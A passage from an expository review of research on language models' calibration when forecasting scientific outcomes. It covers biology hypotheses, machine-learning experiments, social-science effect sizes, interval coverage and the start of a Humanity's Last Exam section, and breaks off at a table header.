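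The model sees seven other results for the same gene. Two are for belumosudil in other cancer cells, where the gene's activity rose by 78% in a lung line and by 11% in a bowel line. Both changes were significant. The other five results showed no significant effect. One is for a different drug in HCT15 cells, and four are for other drugs in other cells.

One of the models that Igoe and colleagues trained wrote in its reasoning that the drug seems to raise the gene's activity rather than lower it, and gave the hypothesis a probability of 20%. In the hidden experiment, the activity rose by 47%, so the hypothesis was false. The forecast had a squared error of 0.04, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

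Episodes have up to 16 such results. For the main scores, each model saw 6,000 test episodes once, with between 2 and 16 results. For the step-by-step analysis, it saw 768 of them 17 times, first with no results and then with one more each time, up to 16. The model started fresh each time, so it could not see its earlier probabilities.

### Three sources, with half of the hypotheses true

| Source | Typical hypothesis | Counts as true if the hidden result is |
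|---|---|---|
| Tahoe-100M: drugs tested on cancer cells | A drug raises or lowers a gene's activity in a cell line | a significant change of at least 0.5 on the log₂ scale, in the stated direction |
| DepMap: genes knocked out in cancer cells | A cell line needs a certain gene to grow | a growth score of −0.5 or lower, with at least a 50% probability that the cells depend on the gene |
| GWAS Catalog: published links between genetic variants and human traits | A variant raises or lowers a trait | a link with p below 5 × 10⁻⁸, in the stated direction |

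Half of the hypotheses in each domain are true, but the underlying data are not evenly split. Only about 9% of Tahoe measurements show a significant change in either direction, and 9.7% of the gene and cell-line pairs in DepMap are dependencies. The GWAS Catalog has the opposite imbalance, because it collects published findings and contains few failures.

"False" usually means that the hidden experiment found no clear effect, and less often that it found the opposite effect. Some results fall near the cutoff. In a DepMap episode about the gene DIS3L, two similar cell lines had growth scores of −0.25 and −0.45, not far from the cutoff of −0.5. Small measurement errors can change the outcome in such cases, so even an ideal forecaster would fall well short of a perfect score.

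All three sources were public before the tests in July 2026, so Igoe and colleagues can't rule out recall as firmly as Sehwag and colleagues, who used studies that appeared after the models' training. But Tahoe covers about 115 million combinations of drug, gene and cell line, and a model is unlikely to have memorized many of them.

### Good ranking, low probabilities

Igoe and colleagues tested two leading commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Both ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752 respectively. An AUROC of 0.752 means that Opus 5 would assign a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about three times in four.

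Yet their Brier scores were 0.288 and 0.277, somewhat worse than the 0.250 from always saying 50%. The one exception was Opus 5's score of 0.202 on genetic variants. Murphy's decomposition shows why GPT-5.6-Sol ranked hypotheses well but scored badly. Its ability to separate true from false hypotheses improved its score by about 0.043, but its miscalibration worsened it by 0.083.

The models' stated probabilities were too low. They differed from the success rate by an average of 26 percentage points for GPT-5.6-Sol and 24 for Opus 5. If nearly all of that gap comes from underestimates, as the reliability diagram suggests, the models gave the hypotheses an average probability of about 25%, even though half of them were true.

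Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, but the term here refers to the probability a model gives a hypothesis, not to its confidence in its own answer. Suppose a model gives a 10% probability to each of 100 hypotheses, and 35 turn out to be true. It is underconfident about the hypotheses by 25 points. But it has also given a 90% probability that each hypothesis is false, and only 65 are false, so it is overconfident in its verdicts by 25 points. The result is therefore compatible with studies that find models overconfident in their own answers, and it does not show that models are underconfident in general.

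### Is it only a wrong base rate?

A model that assigns hypotheses a low starting probability, as would be appropriate for Tahoe and DepMap, where most fail, will look underconfident on a set where half are true. For example, it might start at 9% and rise to 25% after some encouraging results. On the half-true set, the starting odds are ten times as high, so the same results would justify about 77%.

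Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and worsened their ranking of the hypotheses. A correct adjustment would multiply the odds of every hypothesis by the same number and so preserve their order. The models must have adjusted some estimates more than others, so the modest improvement may reflect how poorly they followed the instruction. It is therefore only weak evidence against the base rate as the cause of the poor calibration.

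Two other facts suggest that the miscalibration is related to the base rate. First, it was worst where positive results are rare. Opus 5 had a calibration error of 0.33 on Tahoe and 0.31 on DepMap, but 0.08 on the GWAS Catalog, where positive results are the norm. GPT-5.6-Sol's errors were 0.33, 0.27 and 0.18, in the same order. Second, 88% of the results shown in Tahoe episodes are inconclusive, so a model that estimated the base rate from those results would also expect most hypotheses to fail.

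Igoe and colleagues also tried correcting the probabilities afterward with Platt scaling, which adjusts the log odds with two numbers:

$$\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b.$$

Here $b$ shifts every estimate up or down, as a change of base rate would, and $a$ makes the estimates more or less extreme. The researchers fitted both numbers on half of the episodes in each domain and applied them to the other half. GPT-5.6-Sol's calibration error fell from 0.260 to 0.024 and its Brier score to 0.206. Opus 5's Brier score fell to 0.200. Most of the miscalibration was therefore a distortion of the scale that two numbers could correct. A wrong base rate probably accounts for much of it, but the correction doesn't show how much because it changes $a$ as well as $b$.

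A laboratory that used the same correction would need to fit it to past predictions with a realistic share of true hypotheses. If half of those hypotheses were true, the corrected probabilities would be far too high in ordinary work, where perhaps one hypothesis in ten is true.

### How far one result should move a belief

A model could start from the wrong base rate and still respond correctly to each new result. To examine the response separately, Igoe and colleagues use the weight of evidence, a measure that goes back to the wartime work of Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. If a model's probability was $p_{k-1}$ before result $k$ and $p_k$ after it, the weight it gave to that result is

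$$w_k = 10\log_{10}\left(\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}\Big/\frac{p_{k-1}}{1-p_{k-1}}\right).$$

The unit of weight is the deciban. A rise in probability from 50% to 67% doubles the odds, which is 3 decibans. A rise from 50% to 91%, or from 9% to 50%, multiplies the odds by ten, which is 10 decibans. Results that lower the probability have negative weight.

If a model's updates are the right size, a hypothesis that has just gained 10 decibans should have ten times the odds of being true as one that started at the same probability and gained nothing. The researchers sorted each model's updates by size, measured how much the odds of truth differed, and fitted a line relating the two. A slope of 1 means the updates are the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means the model overreacts, moving its probabilities further than the outcomes justify. The hypotheses being compared had similar starting probabilities,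 so a wrong base rate should not distort the comparison.

Every model had a slope below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B when it answered without reasoning first. When that model raised its probability from 50% to 91%, the evidence justified a rise to only about 57%. GPT-5.6-Sol and Opus 5 had higher slopes but still changed their probabilities more than the evidence justified.

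The figures for models that write their probabilities as text are probably too low. Such a model may give slightly different numbers each time it is given the same evidence, and the researchers sampled each answer only once in this analysis. These random changes look like updates but are unrelated to the truth, so they make overreaction appear larger than it is. Noise isn't the whole explanation, though, because one of the trained models, which always gives the same number for the same input, had a slope of only 0.41.

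A model can overreact to single results and still gain little accuracy from the whole set. All 16 results together moved Opus 5's stated probability toward the truth by an average of 1.39 decibans, about the same as a move from 50% to 58%. On DepMap, neither commercial model became clearly more accurate as it received more results. Much of their discrimination may therefore come from prior information about the drugs and genes.

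The models also differed from experts on which results matter most. Biologists had ranked the types of evidence by relevance. For example, they placed results for the same drug in another cell line above results for a different drug in the same line. On Tahoe, Opus 5 gave more weight to summaries of a drug's overall effect than to specific measurements of the gene in question. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the expert ranking may be wrong in places.

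EDB-Bio tested consistency by giving models a supporting result, then an artificial copy with the effect reversed, then both together. If a model treats the two as separate pieces of evidence, their combined weight should equal the sum of their individual weights. The difference was only 0.26 decibans for GPT-5.6-Sol and 1.55 for Opus 5, but 7.54 for Qwen3 without reasoning. GPT-5.6-Sol therefore combined conflicting evidence almost consistently, even though its probabilities were off by about 26 points on average.

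The slope combines upward and downward moves, so it can't show whether models respond more to bad news than to good news. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) compared the two directions for patients who might need a ventilator. Strong evidence that a patient was getting worse moved the models' risk estimates 20 percentage points further than matched evidence of improvement. The difference remained after adjusting for how much room each estimate had to move.

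### Ibis0: training on the outcomes

Igoe and colleagues then used proper scoring rules to train Qwen3 on 96,000 episodes, 32,000 from each domain. They call the resulting models Ibis0. One version states a probability immediately, and another reasons first. A third, the classifier, produces a single number from the model's internal activity instead of text.

| Model | Brier | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier after Platt scaling |
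|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0 | n/a |
| Qwen3, immediate answer | 0.334 | 0.661 | 0.310 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3, reasoning first | 0.297 | 0.704 | 0.270 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.288 | 0.737 | 0.260 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.752 | 0.239 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, immediate answer | 0.193 | 0.773 | 0.032 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | 0.207 | 0.733 | 0.033 | 0.206 |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.177 | 0.820 | 0.066 | 0.171 |

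The classifier had the best Brier score (0.177) and AUROC (0.820), but it does not state its confidence in words or figures. Among the models that do, the Ibis0 version that answers immediately performed best. Its slope of 0.89 was also the best, and the only one whose margin of error included 1. Reasoning improved the untrained Qwen3's forecasts, but after training, reasoning made the forecasts slightly worse.

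Training made a fairly small open-weight model as good as the leading commercial models at ranking, and much better calibrated. Most of its advantage over Opus 5 disappears once both have had the two-number correction, with Brier scores of 0.192 and 0.200. The classifier's lead remains after the correction. Igoe and colleagues say the correction can't replace training because it needs known outcomes, but their training needed far more of them. For a laboratory with a few hundred past results, correcting a commercial model may be more realistic.

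It is unclear how much biology any of the models used on Tahoe. A gradient-boosted tree trained on the numbers alone, without the names of drugs, genes or cell lines, had a Brier score of 0.221. The Ibis0 version that answers immediately scored 0.215 and the classifier 0.206, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Opus 5 had corrected scores of 0.219 and 0.223. Knowing what the drugs and genes are seems to have added little to what could be predicted from the numbers alone.

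The training and test data also overlap. In 53% of the GWAS test episodes, the hidden result had appeared as evidence in the training or validation data, compared with 10% for DepMap and under 1% for Tahoe. Removing those episodes changed the average Brier scores of the Ibis0 models by at most 0.005. However, the classifier assigned an average probability of 73% to the correct verdict on GWAS hypotheses before seeing any evidence, and seeing all 16 results raised that by only 5 points, so its GWAS score mainly reflects what it had learned in training. On DepMap, it started near 50% and gained 18 points.

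To see whether the skill carries over, the researchers trained classifiers on two domains and tested them on the one left out. They measured how much of the improvement from full training remained:

| Domain left out | Brier with full training | Brier when left out | Calibration gain kept | Discrimination gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tahoe | 0.206 | 0.254 | 86% | 10% |
| DepMap | 0.171 | 0.234 | 64% | 0% |
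| GWAS | 0.154 | 0.299 | 58% | −7% |

On the new domain, the classifier kept most of its calibration but very little of its discrimination. In two of the three cases, it did no better there than predicting 50% every time. The discrimination column uses the resolution term of Murphy's decomposition.

Igoe and colleagues add a caveat to the encouraging calibration result. All three domains have the same artificial balance of true and false hypotheses, so a model that learns from two of them to center its probabilities on 50% will look better calibrated on the third for that reason alone. A fair test would need a new domain with a different share of true hypotheses.

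### Choosing the next experiment

Good probabilities could also help a scientist decide what to measure next. Igoe and colleagues set this up as a game in which a model sees a hypothesis and 16 possible experiments, then chooses which results to reveal, one at a time. A useful choice reduces uncertainty about the hypothesis.

The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

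It is 1 bit at 50% and falls to zero at 0% or 100%. The expected information gain of an experiment $x$ is the current entropy minus the average entropy after its result $y$ comes in:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H(p) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\bigl[H(p \mid x, y)\bigr].$$

Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% probability of being true. If one experiment is equally likely to move that probability to 80% or to 20%, entropy will fall from 1 bit to 0.722 bits either way, so the expected gain is 0.278 bits. If another experiment can only move it to 55% or 45%, the expected gain is 0.007 bits, so the first experiment is the better choice.

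Nobody knows the result in advance, so the researchers had to estimate the average. Their procedure has four steps for each candidate experiment:

1. The Ibis0 classifier estimates the chance that the experiment will have a positive result.
2. A second trained model, the simulator, writes one plausible positive result and one plausible negative result.
3. The classifier estimates the probability of the main hypothesis again, once with each invented result.
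4. A program averages the two entropies, weighted by the chances from step 1, and subtracts the average from the current entropy.

The method selects the candidate with the largest expected gain. This takes five model calls per candidate, so the first choice among 16 experiments takes 80 calls, compared with one call for asking a model to choose directly.

Across 512 episodes in each domain, the first experiment chosen this way yielded an average of 0.155 bits of information. Using real results from the training data instead of simulated ones gave 0.131 bits. When the researchers asked models to name the most informative experiment, no model exceeded 0.062 bits, and random choice gave 0.023. These gains are equivalent to moving a hypothesis from 50% to about 73% with the full procedure, 65% with the best prompted model and 59% with random choice.

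Ibis0 did no better than the other models when the researchers asked it to choose an experiment. Its better probabilities helped only when a program used them to calculate the expected gain of every candidate. A scientist who asks a well-calibrated model which experiment to run may therefore get no benefit from its calibration.

The size of the advantage is open to question. The researchers used the Ibis0 classifier to measure the information gained under every method, which favors the winning method because it chooses whatever that classifier predicts will be most informative. Entropy also falls when the classifier becomes more certain, whether or not the certainty is justified, and the classifier's probabilities move too far in response to results. A result that moves the probability from 50% to 91% counts as a gain of 0.56 bits. Given the classifier's slope of 0.41, that result would justify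 only about 72%, a gain of 0.14 bits.

A better test is how much probability the correct verdict receives. On this measure, the full procedure needed 30–40% fewer experiments to reach a given probability than choosing experiments at random, but it only slightly outperformed Opus 5 with a simple prompt. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of calibration from that of calculation, because no run used the commercial models' probabilities in the same procedure. Corrected probabilities from Opus 5 might have done about as well.

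### Overreaction and apparent overconfidence in biochemistry

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five models to find the best option in each of seven large sets, such as the best conditions for a chemical reaction or the best variant of a protein. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed between 3 and 10 experiments and then saw their real results, taken from published data.

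The models did not reliably beat standard statistical methods, and they kept choosing options close to those they had already tried. They mentioned exploration in their reasoning in 92% of cases, but this intention was almost unrelated to how novel their choices were. A statistical tool that estimates uncertainty helped somewhat. This fits the EDB-Bio result that asking a model to choose an experiment works less well than calculating which one is informative.

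Familiar names could also mislead the models. In one reaction, the best choice for one ingredient was an obscure compound, CgMe-PPh. GPT-5.4 chose it 5.6% of the time and chose the much better-known X-Phos 63.3% of the time. When the researchers disguised the task as a search through meaningless labels, it chose CgMe-PPh 48.5% of the time and X-Phos 12.3% of the time.

Akke and colleagues inferred probabilities from the models' reasoning instead of asking for them. Another model, GPT-5-mini, read each model's reasoning and estimated how likely the model thought each option was to be the best. The researchers then tested whether changes in these beliefs were predictable. A rational forecaster's changes should not be, because a forecaster who expects to raise an estimate tomorrow would raise it today. In all five models, high beliefs tended to fall and low ones to rise, which is a sign of overreaction.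 Errors in GPT-5-mini's estimates could create the same pattern, so the researchers corrected for them and checked the correction on a simulated rational agent. EDB-Bio measures beliefs differently and also finds overreaction, which makes this one of the better-supported findings about how models use experimental results.

The two studies seem to disagree about confidence. Akke and colleagues report Brier scores of about 0.30, an ECE of about 0.29 and an AUROC of only about 0.6, and read this as clear overconfidence in the models, the judge or both. However, their scoring could produce such figures without any overconfidence. The beliefs had to add up to 100% across all the options for one choice, which suits the question of which option is best, but the researchers counted every option in the top third as a success. For a position in a protein with 20 possible amino acids, a model with no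 opinion would give each one 5%, while about 33% would count as successes. That mismatch alone produces an ECE of 0.28 and a Brier score of 0.30, almost exactly the reported values, even though the model's probabilities are too low. Three of the six datasets in this analysis involve choices among amino acids, so the figures are not good evidence that the models were overconfident.

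## Machine learning and social science: predicting how large an effect will be

Every hypothesis in EDB-Bio was either true or false, but many scientific predictions are about how large an effect will be. For example, an engineer might want to know how much a change to a program will raise its score, or a government how much a cash payment will raise school attendance.

Predicted effect sizes, like probabilities, can fail in calibration or in discrimination. They are calibrated if treatments predicted to raise a score by 20 points raise it by 20 points on average. The correlation between predictions and results measures discrimination. If a model predicts that three treatments will raise a score by 10, 20 and 40 points, and they raise it by 5, 10 and 20, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is twice the actual effect.

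Most studies of effect sizes collect only a single predicted size for each effect, which doesn't show how confident the model is. These studies can test whether the predictions have the right order and scale, but not whether the model is more confident in its more accurate predictions. Testing that also requires a probability or an interval for each prediction, and only a few studies have collected either.

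### Changes to machine learning programs

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, used eight past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the most accurate program on a set of data. The tasks included naming dog breeds from photographs, flagging toxic comments and estimating taxi fares. For each task, the researchers started from a middling solution and had three models propose changes, write the code and run it. Half of the time they asked for improvements, and otherwise for changes that looked reasonable but would make the score worse, so that the results would include both gains and losses. This produced 288 ideas, of which they could analyze 269.

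Five models then predicted the new score from the task, the existing code and its score, the idea, and the exact change to the code. To compare tasks with different units, the researchers divided each score change by σ, the standard deviation of the actual score changes on that task.

| Model | R² | Slope, predicted on actual | Slope, actual on predicted | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 82% |
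| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 69% |

The fourth column is calculated from the second and third, as explained below, and the other figures come from Bansal and colleagues. R² is the squared correlation, so Opus 5.5's 0.49 corresponds to a correlation of 0.70. If predictions and outcomes follow a bell curve, a model's top-ranked idea should deliver, on average, √R² of the gain from the best idea, which is 70% for Opus 5.5.

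Always predicting a worse score would have given the right direction at most 57% of the time, so all five models had some skill. They were more accurate on ideas that changed the score by at least 0.25σ, but a researcher learns the actual size of a change only after running the experiment, so this result doesn't show that the models could have identified their reliable predictions in advance. Testing that would require sorting the ideas by predicted size or stated confidence.

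Some predictions were very accurate, while others got the direction of the effect wrong. One task was to predict which requests for a free pizza had succeeded, and one idea was to add a column for the giver's username, where known. Only a successful request has a giver, so the column nearly reveals the outcome. Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96σ and the actual gain was 2.75σ, while Kimi K3 predicted a loss. In a task on dog breeds, GPT-6 Astra proposed a stronger penalty on large weights in one part of the program and predicted that it would make the score worse. Opus 5.5 also predicted a loss, of 1.29σ, but the score improved by 1.00σ.

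Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's R² ranged from 0.94 on toxic comments to 0.39 on dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. Each task has only about 34 ideas, so a few extreme outcomes can dominate these figures. Even so, a model's overall record may be a poor guide to how much to trust it on a new problem.

More reasoning improved the predictions of the three strongest models. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1, and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. It hardly changed for the other two. The researchers also checked whether models favored their own ideas, which would be a kind of overconfidence, and found no such bias. The models rated their own ideas only 0.01σ higher than the other models did, well within the margin of error.

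### What a slope below 1 means

Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates how much an idea will change the score, because all the slopes in the third column are below 1. The slopes come from lines that give each model's average prediction for a given actual change. When an idea improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2σ on average, and Kimi K3 about 0.5σ.

Someone who uses the predictions is in the opposite position, since they know the prediction and want to know the outcome. They need the line that gives the average actual change for each predicted change. If $r$ is the correlation, and $s_p$ and $s_a$ are the standard deviations of the predicted and actual changes, the two slopes multiply to R²:

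$$\underbrace{r\,\frac{s_p}{s_a}}_{\text{predicted on actual}} \times \underbrace{r\,\frac{s_a}{s_p}}_{\text{actual on predicted}} = r^2 = R^2.$$

For Opus 5.5, the second slope is 0.49 / 0.61, or 0.80, so when it predicts an improvement of 2σ, the actual improvement averages about 1.6σ. For someone relying on its predictions, they are somewhat too large, as are those of the other four models.

Both descriptions are correct. The largest outcomes are partly due to things the forecaster could not foresee, so its predictions for those cases look too small afterward. A forecaster that can explain only half of the variation should make predictions that vary less than the outcomes do. If its predicted sizes are perfectly calibrated, the slope of actual on predicted is 1, and the slope of predicted on actual must equal R². For a model as informative as Opus 5.5, that second slope would be 0.49.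 Opus 5.5's slope was higher, at 0.61, so its predictions should have varied less. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so random variation in training will also have flattened the line they fitted.

### Survey experiments and economic trials

In social science, the main finding is that models overestimate the size of effects. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of survey experiments, in which randomly chosen groups read different messages before answering the same questions. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2026, covers 70 experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The research teams had all registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to report only the results they liked.

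The researchers had GPT-4 play the part of many different Americans answering the survey, then compared the simulated answers between groups, rather than asking it directly how large an effect would be. Across the 476 effects in the working paper, its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects. The final study found GPT-4 about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. The correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted by the model's training cutoff, so recall can't explain it. The correlation was lower for 606 effects from 15 "megastudies", which test many interventions at once, but still comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts. Despite the high correlations, the predicted effects were systematically too large.

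A high correlation can also overstate how well a forecaster predicts the effect of interest. An earlier study, *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), asked GPT-4 directly for 24 effect sizes from an experiment on how people react to men and women who express anger at work. The average of 50 answers correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the average forecast of 119 researchers. But the effect sizes varied mostly between the six traits that participants had rated, such as warmth and dominance. A forecaster could therefore score well by knowing which traits anger affects most, without knowing anything about the difference between men and women that the experiment was meant to study.

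Newer models do better at predicting effect sizes when researchers ask for them directly. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all randomized trials, and asked them to predict the effects. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, and Vivalt tested each model only on papers whose results came out after its training cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, that left 862 questions from 21 papers. The model's median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

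On the same 21 papers, a line fitted to predict the reported effect from the forecast had a slope of 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8, and 0.90 for Fable 5. A forecast of 0.20 standard deviations should therefore be lowered to about 0.17 or 0.18. Opus 5.5's predictions in machine learning needed a similar adjustment.

### Why one field reports underestimates and the other overestimates

Part of the disagreement comes from which way the regression line is fitted. Bansal and colleagues regressed the predictions on the outcomes and found the predictions too small, but regressing the outcomes on the predictions makes the predictions look too large, as in economics. This doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because the spread of Opus 5.5's predictions was about 0.87 times that of the actual changes, while GPT-4's simulated surveys gave effects that were too large outright.

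The use of simulated participants probably explains some of the rest. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) describes a similar exercise with 156 psychology experiments and three models, including GPT-4. Most of the main effects reappeared, but they were two to three times as large as in people on a correlation-based scale, which compares the difference between groups with the variation within them. If simulated participants vary less than real people, an effect will look too large on this scale even when the difference between groups is right. Vivalt's direct forecasts avoid this problem, but her models are also much newer than GPT-4, so either change could explain why her effect sizes are more accurate.

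Models can still exaggerate effect sizes when they forecast them directly. Siddiqui and Perera (2026), in *RehearsalBench*, asked ten models how changes such as extra staff or an AI voice agent would affect simulated bank call centers. On average, every model got the direction of each effect right, but all of them overstated several sizes. They overestimated by about fivefold how much repeat calls would rise after a voice agent was added. The true value here is an assumption built into the simulator, so some of the error may lie there.

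The kind of outcome may also matter. Most messages in a survey change opinions only a little, and a model that has learned from published studies, which overrepresent striking results, will tend to predict larger effects. A change to a program can occasionally make a huge difference or ruin the result, and a cautious forecast will underestimate those extremes. No study has yet compared the two fields using the same models, the same form of question and the same line, so how much each explanation matters is unknown.

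### Choosing between two research ideas

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) did measure confidence, but on the simpler question of which of two ideas would score higher. They collected 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards, mostly for language tasks, and removed the results from the descriptions. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B, on most of the pairs. An answer counted as right only if the model chose the better idea when the pair was shown in both orders, so guessing would score 25%.

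Training raised Qwen3's score from 20% to 77%, while GPT-5 scored 61% without special training. Many of the test pairs are old enough that a model may have read about them. On 52 pairs from 2025 in other fields, the best trained version scored 58% and GPT-5 scored 48%, but the margin of error is wide with so few pairs.

The researchers took confidence from token probabilities, so their results bear on stated confidence only indirectly. To cancel any preference for the idea that came first, they averaged the two orders:

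$$\tilde p = \frac{p_{\text{original}} + (1 - p_{\text{swapped}})}{2}.$$

Here both probabilities refer to whichever idea is in the same position, for instance the first.

| Model | Brier before | Brier after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.251 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.269 | 0.213 | 0.155 | 0.121 |

These figures are for models that answer immediately. Versions of Qwen3 that the researchers trained to reason before answering had Brier scores from 0.176 to 0.219 and calibration errors from 0.158 to 0.201.

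Training improved Qwen3's Brier score but made its calibration error worse. This can happen because each probability is an average over the two orders in which a pair of ideas is presented. A model that gives 90% to whichever idea comes first ends up at (0.9 + 0.1) / 2, or 50%, for every pair. The untrained Qwen3 chose the same idea in both orders for only 29% of pairs, so many of its averaged probabilities must have been near 50%. Like any constant forecast at the base rate, these have little calibration error but are no help in choosing an idea. After training, the model's probabilities were further from 50% and usually favored the correct idea. The gain in discrimination outweighed the loss in calibration, but the probabilities were off by 14 points on average and would need correcting before anyone used them to weigh costs against benefits.

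### Intervals: how often the result falls inside

A model can state its confidence in a predicted effect size by giving an interval. For example, it might give 80% confidence that an effect will lie between 0 and 0.2 standard deviations. Coverage is the share of results that fall inside their intervals. 80% intervals should have 80% coverage, and lower coverage means the model is overconfident.

Good coverage alone isn't enough, because a forecaster could reach 80% by giving absurdly wide intervals for four questions in five and absurdly narrow ones for the fifth. The interval score also takes width into account. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ with stated confidence $1-\alpha$, and a result $y$, it is

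$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0).$$

Lower scores are better. With 80% intervals, $2/\alpha$ is 10, so each unit by which the result misses the interval adds as much to the score as ten units of width. If the result is 0.25, the interval from 0 to 0.2 scores 0.2 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.7, and a wider interval from −0.1 to 0.3 scores 0.4. If the result is 0.1, the narrow interval scores 0.2 and the wide one still scores 0.4. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule.

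Vivalt asked for 80% intervals along with the predicted effects. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 future quantities from the news, only 7% of them in science, health or the environment. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked for 95% intervals on existing statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes.

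| Study | Quantity | Stated | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivalt | Effects in economics studies | 80% | 74.7–82.9% for five models, 65.3% for GPT-5.1 |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Future figures in the news | 90% | 61.5–79.1% |
| Hobor and colleagues | Health, personality and labor statistics | 95% | 9–44% |

Vivalt's result is the best evidence so far that models can state usable confidence about the size of an experimental effect. Wider intervals also tended to go with larger errors, so the widths gave some indication of which results were hard to predict. The main weakness is the small number of papers. Predictions about effects from one paper can all miss in the same direction, so 862 questions from 21 papers provide far less information than 862 separate experiments would. The data can't rule out modest overconfidence in the five better models.

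The gap between economics and the health statistics is too large for newer models to explain, and more likely comes from different sources of uncertainty. Hobor and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's 95% intervals held the true value only 20% of the time, while the older GPT-5.1's 80% intervals held it 65% of the time in Vivalt's test. A trial's result varies by chance, and a model can estimate by how much from the planned number of participants. On the questions with known standard errors, this sampling variation accounts for about 39% of GPT-6 Astra's squared error. A population statistic is already fixed, and large surveys measure it precisely, so the interval has to reflect the limits of the model's own knowledge, which are harder to estimate.

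The wording may also have narrowed the intervals. In some questions, Hobor and colleagues asked for a percentage "and a 95% confidence interval", which is also the standard name for a survey's margin of error. A model that gave the margin of error of a large survey would state a very narrow interval, even if its estimate of the percentage was very uncertain.

Asking for a higher confidence level does not close the gap between coverage and the target. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) reports that on rough estimation questions, coverage often levels off far below the target even as the requested confidence rises. Qin and Andriushchenko found that three models widened their intervals when asked for 95% instead of 80%, but not by enough, so coverage fell further short of the requested level. Naming a level does help. GPT-5.4's coverage was 75% when it was asked for 90% intervals and 68% when no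 level was specified.

Extra reasoning raised the coverage of Opus 4.5's 90% intervals from 65% to 73% on the news questions but did little for GPT-5.1's. On the population statistics, it did not consistently improve accuracy or coverage.

Past results can repair the coverage. Hobor and colleagues used a method called conformal prediction, which works as follows:

1. Set aside some questions with known answers, here 30% of each group.
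2. For each one, divide the model's error by the width of its interval.
3. Find the value $q$ that about 95% of these ratios do not exceed.
4. Replace each new interval with one that extends $q$ times the old width on either side of the model's estimate.

If $q$ is 2, every new interval is four times as wide as the model's original one. Rescaling the intervals this way brought coverage close to 95% in most groups. Like Platt scaling, the method works only if new questions resemble the old ones, and within each group it doesn't change which predictions look most certain.

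## Technical questions with known answers: Humanity's Last Exam and medical tests

Exam questions, like the population statistics that Hobor and colleagues asked about, have known answers, but researchers have tested many more models on exams than on those statistics. Calibration errors of 40 or 50 points are still common on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), while errors on medical exams are closer to 10. The exams contain very different questions, and how their builders chose them explains part of the gap.

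### How the exam works

Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, competing for $500,000 in prizes. About 41% of the 2,500 public questions are in mathematics, 11% in biology or medicine, 9% in physics and 7% in chemistry. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest need a short exact answer.

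In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026), the model has to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. A second model, o3-mini, compares the answer with the official one and copies the stated confidence. If it finds none, it records 100%, so a model that often left the figure out would look more overconfident than it was.

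The public leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam has no measure of discrimination, so it doesn't show whether models are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

### Accuracy and calibration error since early 2025

A model that stated 100% confidence on every answer would have a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers. This error is a useful baseline because it falls as accuracy rises. The last column of the table lists it for each model.

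| Listed | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always stated 100% |
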